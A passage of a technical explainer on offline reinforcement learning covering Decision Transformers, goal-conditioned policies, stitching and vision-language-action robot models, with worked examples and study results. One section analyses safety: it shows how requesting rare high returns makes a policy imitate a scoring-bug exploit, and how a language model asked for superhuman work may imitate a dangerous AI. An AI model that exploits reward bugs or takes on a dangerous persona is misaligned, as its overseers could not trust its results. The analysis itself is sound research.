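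Suppose the user requests a return of 3. The good branch requires three rewarding actions, which have probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The bad branch requires six, which have probability $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$. A return of 3 is therefore about 16 times as likely on the bad branch, and a policy conditioned on it chooses that branch about 94% of the time. The policy is also more likely to choose the bad branch for any other whole-number return from 1 to $H/2$.

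Only a return above $H/2$ identifies the good branch, because the bad branch can't produce one. The probability of such a return in the data is at most $0.5 \times 10^{-H/2}$. For an episode of 20 steps, this is

$$0.5 \times 10^{-10} = 5 \times 10^{-11}$$

or one trajectory in 20 billion. The guarantee for deterministic environments with full coverage still holds, but an engineer would need an enormous dataset to benefit from it.

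Dynamic programming needs far less data here. In 100 trajectories, about 50 start on the good branch, and about five of those take the rewarding action at least once. Those five are enough to learn that the action earns a point and leaves the agent able to take it again. Q-learning can combine these facts into a policy that repeats the action until the episode ends, whereas return conditioning needs the data to contain a whole trajectory that already does this.

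Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar problem in a physics simulator, where a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The data come from a random walk that drifts towards the top right. They labelled the data with three reward functions. The dense reward increases gradually towards the goal, and the sparse reward is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. The third is also 1 inside the goal, but it is -1 in a surrounding ring that they call the "ring of fire".

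With the dense reward, the return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method. They did worse with the sparse reward. With the ring, they never achieved a positive return, because a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than inside the goal. The movements and the environment were the same in all three cases, so the data contained the same information about how to reach the centre. Whether the policy could use that information depended on how the reward labels grouped the trajectories.

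### Letting the model propose the target

If a user can easily request too high a return, the model could choose the target itself. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) did this in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, using a single network for 41 Atari games. They trained it on 4.1 billion steps recorded while DQN agents were learning, so the data range from beginner to expert play.

At each step, the network receives the recent images and predicts a probability for each possible return before it predicts the action. The program then samples a target return $R$ using the score

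$$\log P(R \mid \text{history}) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

in place of the log-probability alone. Returns run from −20 to 100, and $\kappa$ is 10. Raising the return from 40 to 70 adds 2.5 to the second term, which multiplies its relative probability by about 12. A return of 70 therefore becomes the more likely target unless the network considers it at least 12 times less probable than 40. If the network gives a return almost no probability, it remains an unlikely target. This resembles the prior in Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example, but here the program samples a new target at every step.

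Lee and colleagues' network averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the games' scores, compared with 101% for the training data. It also beat behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. A smaller version did better when trained on all of the data than when trained on only the best 10% of trajectories. That 10% still contained hundreds of millions of steps, so a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation for the difference than in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments. The result is therefore fairly good evidence for transfer from poor play to good play, although Lee and colleagues evaluated only one training run.

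The formula for choosing targets treats all games alike, although their returns differ greatly. In TimePilot, for example, the best recorded return is far below 100, so much of the shared scale is irrelevant. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) addresses this by replacing the formula's second term with the logarithm of the share of episodes at each return that carry an expert label, calculated from each game's own data.

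It also corrects the network's predicted returns. After the first few frames of a game, the program measures how far the average prediction is from the frequencies in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If the divergence is $D$, the prediction gets a weight of $1/(1 + D)$ in the log-probability and the recorded frequencies get the rest, so each gets half when $D$ is 1. The method requires no retraining, and Tatematsu and Wachi report better performance across a wide range of games. But it can't set a target for a game without recorded episodes from that game.

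Lee and colleagues also kept five games out of training, including Pong and Space Invaders, then trained the network further on a million steps from each, which the paper describes as 1% of the game's data. The pretrained Decision Transformer did better than the other methods they compared, and all the pretrained networks beat CQL trained from scratch on the new game. Training on the 41 earlier games therefore helped with new ones once the weights had changed, but Lee and colleagues did not establish that the fixed network could play an unfamiliar game when given a high target.

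### A number on one scale

A target return selects a level of one fixed reward and can't express a new reward function. The commuter's scale from zero to three counts coffee and punctuality. Suppose she now wants to spend her mornings in the sun. A walk through the park and a ride on a dark bus can both have a return of two, so a request for two produces a mixture of them, and no other number on the scale specifies sun either. The diary may contain everything she needs to know about sunny routes, but she can't ask for one with a target return.

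The Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses one network for 41 different reward functions, but a user can't specify a new one through the return. The images identify the game, and training has already linked each game to its reward. For example, a user couldn't enter a return that means "lose at Breakout as slowly as possible" or "hit only the red bricks".

An experiment in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* comes closer to a counterexample. The researchers trained Q-Align DT only on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, then gave it a task in which the robot had to run at a specified speed, with a new reward that penalized the gap between actual and specified speed. The return input was the only means of controlling the robot.

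Suitable returns for the slowest and fastest speeds were found by running the robot with 40 candidate values near an initial guess and keeping the best value for each speed. Returns for intermediate speeds were interpolated between these two. Q-Align DT averaged −142.3 on the new task, while the Decision Transformer averaged −764.6 after the same procedure. With only five candidates, Q-Align DT still averaged −158.5.

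This worked because the old reward was forward speed minus a penalty for using the motors, so a higher return usually means a faster run, and choosing a return amounts to choosing a speed. The researchers had to find the right return by trial, and the program kept updating that return with the old reward. The experiment shows that one return scale can serve several related tasks if the control is precise, but it would not help a user who wanted the robot to run backwards.

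A short expert demonstration can indicate which reward the expert was pursuing, which a return alone can't. Prompt-DT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, receives a short piece of an expert trajectory from the desired task before the usual input. On the speed task, it averaged −38.6 with five-step prompts and −188.4 without prompts. However, Prompt-DT had trained on many tasks from the same family, each with its own speed, so a new speed is a new goal of a known kind. Someone also has to supply an expert demonstration of it.

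Another extension, Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (2023), takes a target return and a limit on an unwanted quantity, such as the number of collisions. The user can change the limit after training. The commuter could ask to be on time while spending at most three pounds, then lower the limit to two. She could choose different trade-offs between punctuality and spending, but she still couldn't replace spending with carbon emissions unless the training data had labels for them. Adding a limit also makes coverage harder, because the data must contain suitable combinations of both quantities.

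### Staying close to the data

The difficulty of exceeding the data may make conditioned policies safer. A maximiser searches for the action with the highest estimated value, which may be one that nobody has tried or that exploits an error in the reward. A conditioned policy instead imitates behaviour that led to a good score. Sam Marks argued in a 2022 post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, that agents built this way have safety advantages over other reinforcement learning agents but are somewhat less capable.

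The argument has a precise form when the environment is deterministic and the network fits the data perfectly. The conditioned policy then produces each trajectory $\tau$ as often as it occurs among the recorded episodes with return $z$, which means

$$P(\tau \mid z) = \frac{P(\tau, z)}{P(z)} \le \frac{P(\tau)}{P(z)}$$

Suppose one recorded episode in a million contains a dangerous shortcut and one in ten has the requested return. The conditioned policy then takes the shortcut in at most one episode in 100,000, whereas a maximiser takes it every time if it has the highest score. Russo's trust-region result involves similar caution.

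But the bound weakens as the requested return becomes rarer. Imagine a racing game in which one recorded episode in 1,000 exploits a scoring bug and scores 100 points. Honest play scores at least 50 in one episode in ten, but 100 in only one in 10,000. If the user requests at least 50 points, about 1% of the matching episodes exploit the bug. If the user requests 100, about 91% do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related risk for language models. When a prompt calls for work far beyond human ability, the most plausible author for the model to imitate may be a dangerous AI system.

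For a return absent from the data, $P(z)$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The policy's behaviour then depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues' regulariser keeps the policy close to the best recorded trajectories, whereas Q-Align DT moves towards maximisation. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proves that, under idealised assumptions, the model chooses the action with the highest critic value as the target return grows without limit. The proof considers only actions that occur in the data, but it allows combinations of them that no recorded trajectory contains.

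Online training can also weaken the protection. Suppose an agent repeatedly requests a return that a tenth of its recent episodes reached, then trains on the new episodes. Each round can make a rare behaviour up to ten times as common. After six rounds it could be up to a million times as common, so the original data no longer guarantee that the one-in-a-million shortcut stays rare. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses this kind of loop. Marks suggested that online training might preserve the safety advantages while narrowing the gap in capability, and he proposed experiments to test this.

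## Reaching a goal from a state it was never paired with

A goal-conditioned policy can be asked to reach a goal from a state when both appear in its training data, but never in the same trajectory. Suppose the commuter's diary has trips from home to the station, and her neighbour's diary has trips from the station to the swimming pool. An engineer trains a policy on both diaries, then asks it to go from home to the pool. No recorded trip includes both places, so getting there requires *stitching*, or combining parts of different recorded trajectories into a new route.

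### A pairing without a training signal

The commuter can cycle north from home to the station, and a tram runs from there to the pool. She has also sometimes walked south from home to the park. Hindsight labelling pairs each action with places she reached later in the same trip, so the diaries give three kinds of training example.

| State | Goal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Station | Cycle north |
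| Home | Park | Walk south |
| Station | Pool | Take the tram |

The training loss measures errors on these examples only. Suppose two networks agree on all three, but when the user asks for the pool from home, one outputs "cycle north" and the other "walk south". They have the same loss, so training gives no reason to prefer the one that reaches the pool. The reweighting formula gives $0/0$ here, as it does for a return that never occurs in the data.

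Dynamic programming can find the route. If every action has a fixed result, the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ is

$$V(s, g) = \max_a \gamma\, V(s', g), \qquad V(g, g) = 1$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and the discount $\gamma$ makes longer routes worth less. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the goal be the pool. The tram gives the station a value of 0.9, and cycling north then gives home a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The park has no recorded connection to the pool, so walking south is worth nothing. The calculation joins a move from one diary to a move from the other, because it can use any recorded move for any goal. Hindsight labels use a move only for the places that its own trip went on to reach. Q-learning makes the same calculation from sampled moves, an approach called *temporal-difference (TD) learning*.

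Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that return-conditioned learning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues' shortest-path demonstration is weak evidence against this, because its random walks had probably paired most starting nodes with the goal.

### Why more data need not help

Neural networks often give correct outputs for inputs that were not in their training data, but Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that a missing pairing calls for an unusual kind of generalisation. Supervised learning's guarantees cover new samples from the same source as the training data, such as new photographs of the same kinds of animal. Stitching requires *combinatorial generalisation*, which means handling new combinations of familiar states and goals. If the commuter and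 her neighbour kept their diaries for another ten years without changing their habits, the diaries would still contain no trip from home to the pool.

The proof uses five states. One person always travels from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. They make the same number of trips, and the data don't record who made which. A policy cloned from the combined data goes from state 3 to states 4 and 5 equally often, because it has no information about where the traveller started. On average, it visits each state as often as the two people do. But when it starts from state 2, it reaches state 4 half the time, although neither person ever travels from state 2 to state 4.

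The data can therefore cover every state and move on a route without including a trip from its start to its end. Ghugare and colleagues measure combinatorial generalisation by comparing a policy's success on start and goal pairs from within recorded trips with its success on pairs from the cloned policy's trips. Many pairs can be missing from the data. For example, ten recorded routes into a station and ten out of it can be joined into 100 journeys, none of which was recorded.

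Researchers also use "stitching" to mean picking out a rare short route when most recorded routes are long. Larger datasets can help with this because they contain more examples of the short route.

### Tests on unseen pairings

Ghugare and colleagues trained goal-conditioned Decision Transformers in two tiny environments to see what a network does with a state and goal that were never paired in training. In the five-state environment, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, and three reached the goal. They then varied the inputs to see which ones affected the networks' actions. The three successful networks ignored the goal at the starting state and always moved up, which happened to be correct. The other seven ignored the state and moved right whenever the goal was state 4, which had always worked in the training data.

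In a second version of the data, the correct first action depended on the goal, which removed the lucky shortcut. The table shows how many of the ten networks succeeded.

| Environment | Same first action for every goal | First action depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Five states | 3 | 0 |
| Seven states | 10 | 0 |

All 13 successful networks succeeded without using the goal at the point where it should have affected their output, so success on an unseen pairing does not prove that a network has joined two routes.

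Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the state-goal pairs tested in the D4RL mazes already occur in the training data, even though the mazes were meant to test stitching. Emmons and colleagues' AntMaze results with goal coordinates may therefore have required little stitching.

Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same mazes, using a rolling ball and a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. They randomized the starting points and goals within each region so that the robot's location alone would not determine which way to go. The tests required travel from one region to another.

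Both the Decision Transformer and the feedforward network did poorly on these journeys. In the ball mazes, ten times as much data (10 million steps) barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. These results fit the theoretical argument, but the standard network had only three attention layers, so the experiment can't rule out an effect at much larger scales.

### Adding the missing pairs

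An engineer can try to construct a pairing that the training data lack. Ghugare and colleagues do this with *temporal data augmentation*, which changes the goals in some training examples. Here is how it works for the example of cycling north from home to the station.

1. Before training, a clustering algorithm groups similar states from all trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks another state from the same group as the original goal. Here this could be the station at the start of one of the neighbour's trips.
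3. It picks a later state from that trip, such as the pool, and makes it the new goal.

In the new example, cycling north from home is a way to reach the pool. In the experiments, half of the examples had their goals replaced this way. Augmentation improved the feedforward network's performance on five of the six maze tasks. Across ten environments, some with image inputs, it raised the performance of supervised methods by up to a factor of 2.5.

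The method needs a way to tell which states are close together. Straight-line distance worked surprisingly well, even between images, but it treats two points on opposite sides of a wall as close when the route between them may be long. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained with this augmentation often produced paths that crossed walls. The new labels also don't favour short routes, because any later state on the second trip can become the goal.

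After training, the user can still give the model any goal as an input. The algorithm joins routes earlier, when it prepares the training examples. Ghugare and colleagues prove that applying this joining step once approximates switching once between the policies that collected the data. A route across several regions may need more than one switch.

### Stitching returns

The same problem arises when the objective is a return. In one of Ghugare and colleagues' tasks, each recorded trajectory collects one of two keys, and the user requests a return of 2, which requires both keys. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example with one state, three steps and three recorded trajectories, whose returns are 80, 81 and 75. In the version below, each trajectory repeats one action, and the step rewards are illustrative values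 that add up to those returns. The return-to-go at each step is in brackets.

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 50 (80) | 20 (30) | 10 (10) |
| $a_2$ | 46 (81) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |
| $a_3$ | 30 (75) | 25 (45) | 20 (20) |

If the user requests 81, the policy takes $a_2$ and receives 46. The program subtracts this from the target, leaving 35, which again matches only $a_2$. The remaining target also matches only $a_2$ at the last step, so the policy repeats the second trajectory. Taking $a_2$ first and then $a_3$ twice would have earned $46 + 25 + 20 = 91$, but that route needs a return-to-go of 45 after the first step, not 35.

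Liu and colleagues therefore drop the subtraction. At each step, their method, reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning, uses the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state as the target. In the example, the targets are 81, 45 and 20, and the policy earns 91. They prove that in a deterministic environment the method does at least as well as using any valid target with the usual subtraction.

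When there are many states, a second network has to predict the highest return-to-go. Liu and colleagues use quantile regression, which learns a value at least as high as a chosen share $\alpha$ of the recorded returns. If the best return follows a state in only 10% of the records, their theorem requires $\alpha$ above 0.95. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories led to the goal, the method produced a stitched route with $\alpha = 0.95$ but not with $\alpha = 0.85$.

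However, 91 is still not the best possible total. The first step offers a reward of 50, but the method chose $a_2$ because its complete trajectory had the higher return. To correct this, Liu and colleagues relabel the data from the last step backwards:

$$\tilde g_h = r_h + \max\big(f^\star(s_{h+1}),\, \tilde g_{h+1}\big)$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, $\tilde g_h$ is the new label and $f^\star(s_{h+1})$ is the highest previous label for the next state. At the first step, the label is now $50 + 45 = 95$ for $a_1$ and $46 + 45 = 91$ for $a_2$, so the policy chooses $a_1$ and earns 95. In a deterministic environment with $H$ steps, $H - 1$ passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

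Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses labels from the previous pass and doesn't need the optimal value of the next state. The difference is subtle, because repeating the formula spreads the best values backwards, as in value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming.

Without the relabelling passes, the method improved only slightly on the Decision Transformer. It raised the average score on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets by less than two points, to about 76.5, and scored between 1 and 4 on the two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, where the Decision Transformer scored 0. A variant that also learned action values by dynamic programming scored about 50 on the one medium-sized task where Liu and colleagues tested it.

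The user also can no longer choose the return, because the system always conditions on the highest one it predicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in stochastic environments, where the highest recorded return may have been due to luck.

### Conditioning on a reachable value

Lei and colleagues keep the goal as an input and add an estimate $Q$ of the probability of reaching it, with later arrivals counting for less. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g, Q)$. One network estimates this probability for the recorded actions. Another part of the system learns the highest estimate among the actions recorded in each state, using regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. When the policy acts, the user supplies the goal and the system supplies the highest $Q$. This method, called Q-conditioned maximisation, avoids TD updates, which can make training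 unstable.

Their explanation of how this produces stitching has a gap. In their example, one trajectory runs from $s_0$ through $s_2$ to $s_3$, and another runs from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to the goal. They give the first move from $s_0$ a probability of one half of reaching the goal. That is correct if the agent might take either route from $s_2$, but the only recorded trajectory from $s_0$ never reached the goal, so the recorded frequency is zero. Taking a maximum doesn't supply the missing value. The network that estimates the probability still has to generalise to the pairing of $s_0$ with the goal, so the original problem remains in that network.

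It may still generalise better there. On Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, the method improved both the Decision Transformer and the feedforward network on every task, and it generally beat temporal augmentation. Lei and colleagues also adapted it to D4RL's AntMaze tasks, using the predicted highest $Q$ in place of a return. The table shows its best scores during training alongside the scores of CQL and implicit Q-learning, which both use TD learning.

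| Maze | Decision Transformer | Q-conditioned | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 0.8 | 49.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.5 | 51.7 | 71.0 | 83.5 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 53.5 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 30.2 | 36.3 | 53.0 |

Supervised training with estimated values therefore closed much of the gap, and it roughly matched CQL in the large mazes. In these tasks, however, the system chooses the value and there is no separate goal input, so the user has nothing to set. In the version with goals, the user can still change the destination, and the added components only help the policy reach it.

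### Is temporal-difference learning necessary?

The two diaries are easy to join at the station because both travellers pass through exactly the same spot. A robot with many joints almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its trajectories rarely meet. To join them, even dynamic programming depends on a network that treats similar states alike. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether other methods with the same kind of network could also stitch.

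They compared TD learning with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn values from what happened later in the same trajectory rather than from an estimate of the next state's value. The agents moved boxes around a grid without walls and collected their own data, 500 million steps in total. The researchers designed two tests.

- **Quarters.** In training, the agent moves boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent one. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two familiar transfers.
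- **Few-to-Many.** In training, some boxes are already in place. In the test, none are, so the agent has to move more boxes than any training task required.

In the Quarters test with one box, DQN with TD updates succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. This supports the conventional view. But DQN's success rate fell as more boxes were added, to 0% with four. The agents sometimes moved one box towards the final quarter too early, creating an arrangement they had never seen in training.

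Monte Carlo methods did better in the Few-to-Many test. After training to move two of three boxes, most could move all three with only a small drop in success. DQN with TD updates had almost no drop. The Monte Carlo version of DQN performed poorly throughout, probably because it explored badly.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight of 1,024. This improved test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and the gain was larger than the difference between the two. They conclude that TD learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching and that scale matters more.

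This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that extra layers did not help a Decision Transformer, because the experiments tested different things. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents estimate a value for every action and favour the highest, whereas a Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions. Their agents also explored, so they may occasionally have moved a box already in place and gained some experience of the missing combinations. The study weakens the claim that only TD learning can stitch, but it included no policy trained only to imitate, so it doesn't show that a larger one would stitch.

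All of these critics take the goal as an input, so a user can change the goal without retraining. The agent still has to compare the values of its actions before choosing one, a small step that a directly conditioned policy skips.

### Knowledge the policy cannot combine

A user could get the original policy from home to the pool by entering the station as the goal, waiting until the policy arrived, and then entering the pool. Both state-goal pairings are in the training data, so a well-trained network can complete both legs with the same fixed weights. It lacks only the inference that the way to the station is also the first part of the way to the pool.

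A failure to stitch differs from a lack of information, such as the near-absence of running in D4RL's random datasets. Here the data contain all the information the new goal requires, and the network has learned to make each necessary move under some other goal. It can't use those moves for this goal because training associated each one with the destinations of the trips in which it occurred. A planner with an accurate world model would join the two legs by searching through the moves. For a conditioned policy, someone has to connect the legs during training or choose intermediate goals while the policy runs.

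## Robots that are told the task in words

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. The instruction is its conditioning input. Words can describe far more goals than a number or a pair of coordinates can, and most of these models contain a network that could already interpret many such descriptions before it was used to control a robot.

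### From a sentence to a movement

That network is a vision-language model, trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures. In a robot policy, engineers call it the *backbone*. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of making it produce actions. RT-2, an early model from 2023, treats movements as tokens and predicts them the way a language model predicts words. $\pi_0$ connects the backbone to a second transformer, the *action expert*, which specialises in movement.

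Its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ has about 3 billion parameters in the backbone and 300 million in the action expert (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). The action expert receives the camera images and the instruction only through the backbone's internal representations.

The expert outputs a short series of movements at a time. During training, the algorithm mixes a recorded series $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

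$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The expert learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from this mixture, the images and the instruction. To act, it starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts, which turns the noise into movements.

The training data are demonstrations, usually by a person operating the robot, and each contains images, actions and a single instruction. Hindsight labels are unnecessary because the operator was already carrying out the instruction. Engineers typically train on recordings from many robots, then fine-tune on demonstrations from the robot they want to use.

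This design looks well suited to switching between goals. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up carrots, and its backbone can find an aubergine in an image. Picking up the aubergine then requires only a familiar movement towards a different place. The user would state the new goal in words, the backbone would locate the object, and the action expert would reuse the grasping movements it has already learned.

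### Training without the instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot policy needs its instructions by training one without them. In their first pilot experiment, the model learned from simulated demonstrations and then attempted 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of household manipulation. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

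The second pilot used the four task sets of LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task set | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three sets, each scene belongs to one task, so the image is enough to identify the task. In the Goal set, ten tasks share the same scene. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, about the same rate as the model without instructions.

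For the third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The model without instructions almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, while a model with instructions averaged a 55.2% success rate there.

Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable, but one is over 60% higher than the other, so the instructions carried information in these recordings. The pilots show that a model trained with instructions could ignore them on many benchmarks and still score well, but they can't establish that it does ignore them. On the Goal set, by contrast, the model needed the instructions and used them.

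### What the instruction adds to the scene

The reweighting formula explains the pattern if the instruction $\ell$ takes the place of the outcome. With $v$ for the images, the policy factors into

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The first factor is how often demonstrators took action $a$ when they saw the scene $v$. The fraction adjusts that frequency for the instruction.

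Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove, and the bowl goes into the drawer in half of the demonstrations and onto the stove in the other half. If the instruction names the drawer, the fraction is $1/0.5 = 2$ for a movement that only the drawer task involves and zero for one that only the stove task involves. The instruction therefore determines which of these movements the policy makes. If every demonstration in the scene uses the drawer instead, both probabilities in the fraction are one for every recorded action, so the fraction is also one and the policy reduces to $p(a \mid v)$.

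Lian and colleagues express the same limit in terms of information:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the shared information is at most 3.3 bits. If the scene has only one task, it is zero, and a network that ignores the instruction has the same training loss as one that reads it.

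If the user asks the robot to use the stove in a scene where everyone used the drawer, the formula again gives $0/0$, even if the robot has used a stove in other scenes.

The imbalance is common because operators collect robot data by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it many times. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add that a demonstration provides a new image at every step but only one instruction, so a network has far more visual detail than language to predict actions from.

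### The right object, but a failed grasp

A robot can also understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out. Fang and colleagues measured understanding and skill separately on 50 simulated tasks, most of which ask the robot to put one object on another. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object (which they call *intention*), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task.

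The table gives the results, in percent, for a version of $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on BridgeData V2. "Unseen" means absent from the fine-tuning data, because nobody outside the company can check what $\pi_0$ was trained on before fine-tuning.

| Test | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unseen object to move | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Unseen destination | 100.0 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
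| Both unseen | 84.7 | 56.9 | 21.5 |
| Reworded action | 88.9 | 63.9 | 38.5 |
| Indirect description with distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

When both objects were unseen, the robot approached the right one in 85% of trials but completed only 22% of the tasks. Fang and colleagues conclude that the backbone provides a general plan, but the policy often fails to turn it into movement. Grasping performance varied by up to 40% when only the destination changed, even though picking up the object should require the same movement, so the policy's grasping skill depended partly on the rest of the task.

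The intention measure probably overstates how well the model understands language. The simpler scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so the robot has few other things to approach. In a harder test, the instruction described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable and the scene included a toy rabbit. Attempts on the wrong object rose sharply, though they had stayed near zero in tests with only the indirect description or only the distracting objects.

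Rewording instructions affected models differently. When Fang and colleagues replaced common verbs with rarer ones, SpatialVLA's intention score fell from 100% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$ on paraphrased instructions restored its intention score to 98.6%, but rewording still reduced its success rate from 56.6% to 45.1%.

### Instructions as task labels

A model that can tell ten instructions apart may have learned only which routine goes with each one. Xu and colleagues conclude from several benchmark studies that most vision-language-action models use an instruction to identify a known task rather than as a description of what to do.

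LIBERO-PRO tests this by changing the original LIBERO tasks. In its Position test, the requested object swaps places with another. In its Task test, the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object in it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran similar tests on six models and recorded where the gripper first closed.

When the instruction changed, three of the models still went to the place that the scene's original task required. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, responded to the new instruction, but they mostly went to where the newly named object had been in its own training scenes, even though something else was now there.

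Zhang and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ still represented the object's location. When they moved the object, attention from its name in the instruction shifted to its new position in the image. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the action expert. One passes through the image representations, which combine the object's name with its location. The other leads directly from the words to the actions.

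| Condition | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image guides the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it back towards the remembered place. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. When objects were moved, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one as the model acted raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. Part of the failure therefore came from how the model used what it had already learned.

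Paraphrases expose a similar problem. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) paraphrased the instructions for LIBERO's Goal tasks and changed nothing else. The success rate of the VLA-Adapter model fell from 98.2% to 46.8%. Yet in 67.5% of cases, its predicted actions were closer to those for the correct original instruction than to those for any of the other nine. In a smaller test, replacing one internal feature with its counterpart from the original wording raised success from 60% to 96%. The information that identified the task was still present after the paraphrase, but the action module could not use it in its altered form.

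Their remedy, *semantic re-binding*, encodes the instruction with a separate language model that never sees the image, then trains a new action module on the resulting encoding. Training used only the original instructions, yet VLA-Adapter's success rate on paraphrases rose to 70.9%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, which already handled paraphrases fairly well, the rate rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%. These gains don't show that the robot can pursue a new task, because the paraphrases describe familiar ones.

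### Two remedies on new instructions

LangForce changes the training objective. Alongside the usual policy, it trains a branch that predicts actions from the images alone, and it adds a term meant to maximise

$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v)$$

This is the logarithm of the fraction in the factored policy. It is high when the instruction is easier to guess from the scene and the action together than from the scene alone. The implementation follows this idea only loosely. It estimates the first probability using features from the branch that sees no instruction, and features computed from the image can't contain more information about the instruction than the image itself, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mechanism the formula describes.

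On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up green, blue and yellow blocks, then asked for a red one. With LangForce, the arm succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the same model without it and 7 for $\pi_{0.5}$. LangForce improved on the base model when given a new goal of a known kind, here a new colour, but most attempts still failed, and the small lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ is weak evidence of an advantage.

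Xu and colleagues instead change how the action expert is initialized. It normally starts with random weights, and they argue that it then learns visual shortcuts and damages the backbone's language abilities as the two train together. Their method, APT, first trains the expert to predict actions from images alone, while the backbone stays fixed. It then adds the instructions through new layers and trains the whole model. The expert learns $p(a \mid v)$ first so that training in the second stage can focus on what the instruction adds.

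The next table shows average success in percent over LIBERO-PRO's four task sets, as measured by Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Object moved | New object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 27 | 28 |

LangForce made the model more responsive to a new instruction but worse at finding an object that had moved. APT improved both abilities, though it still failed in nearly three quarters of trials. The models differ in their architecture and earlier training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of either remedy.

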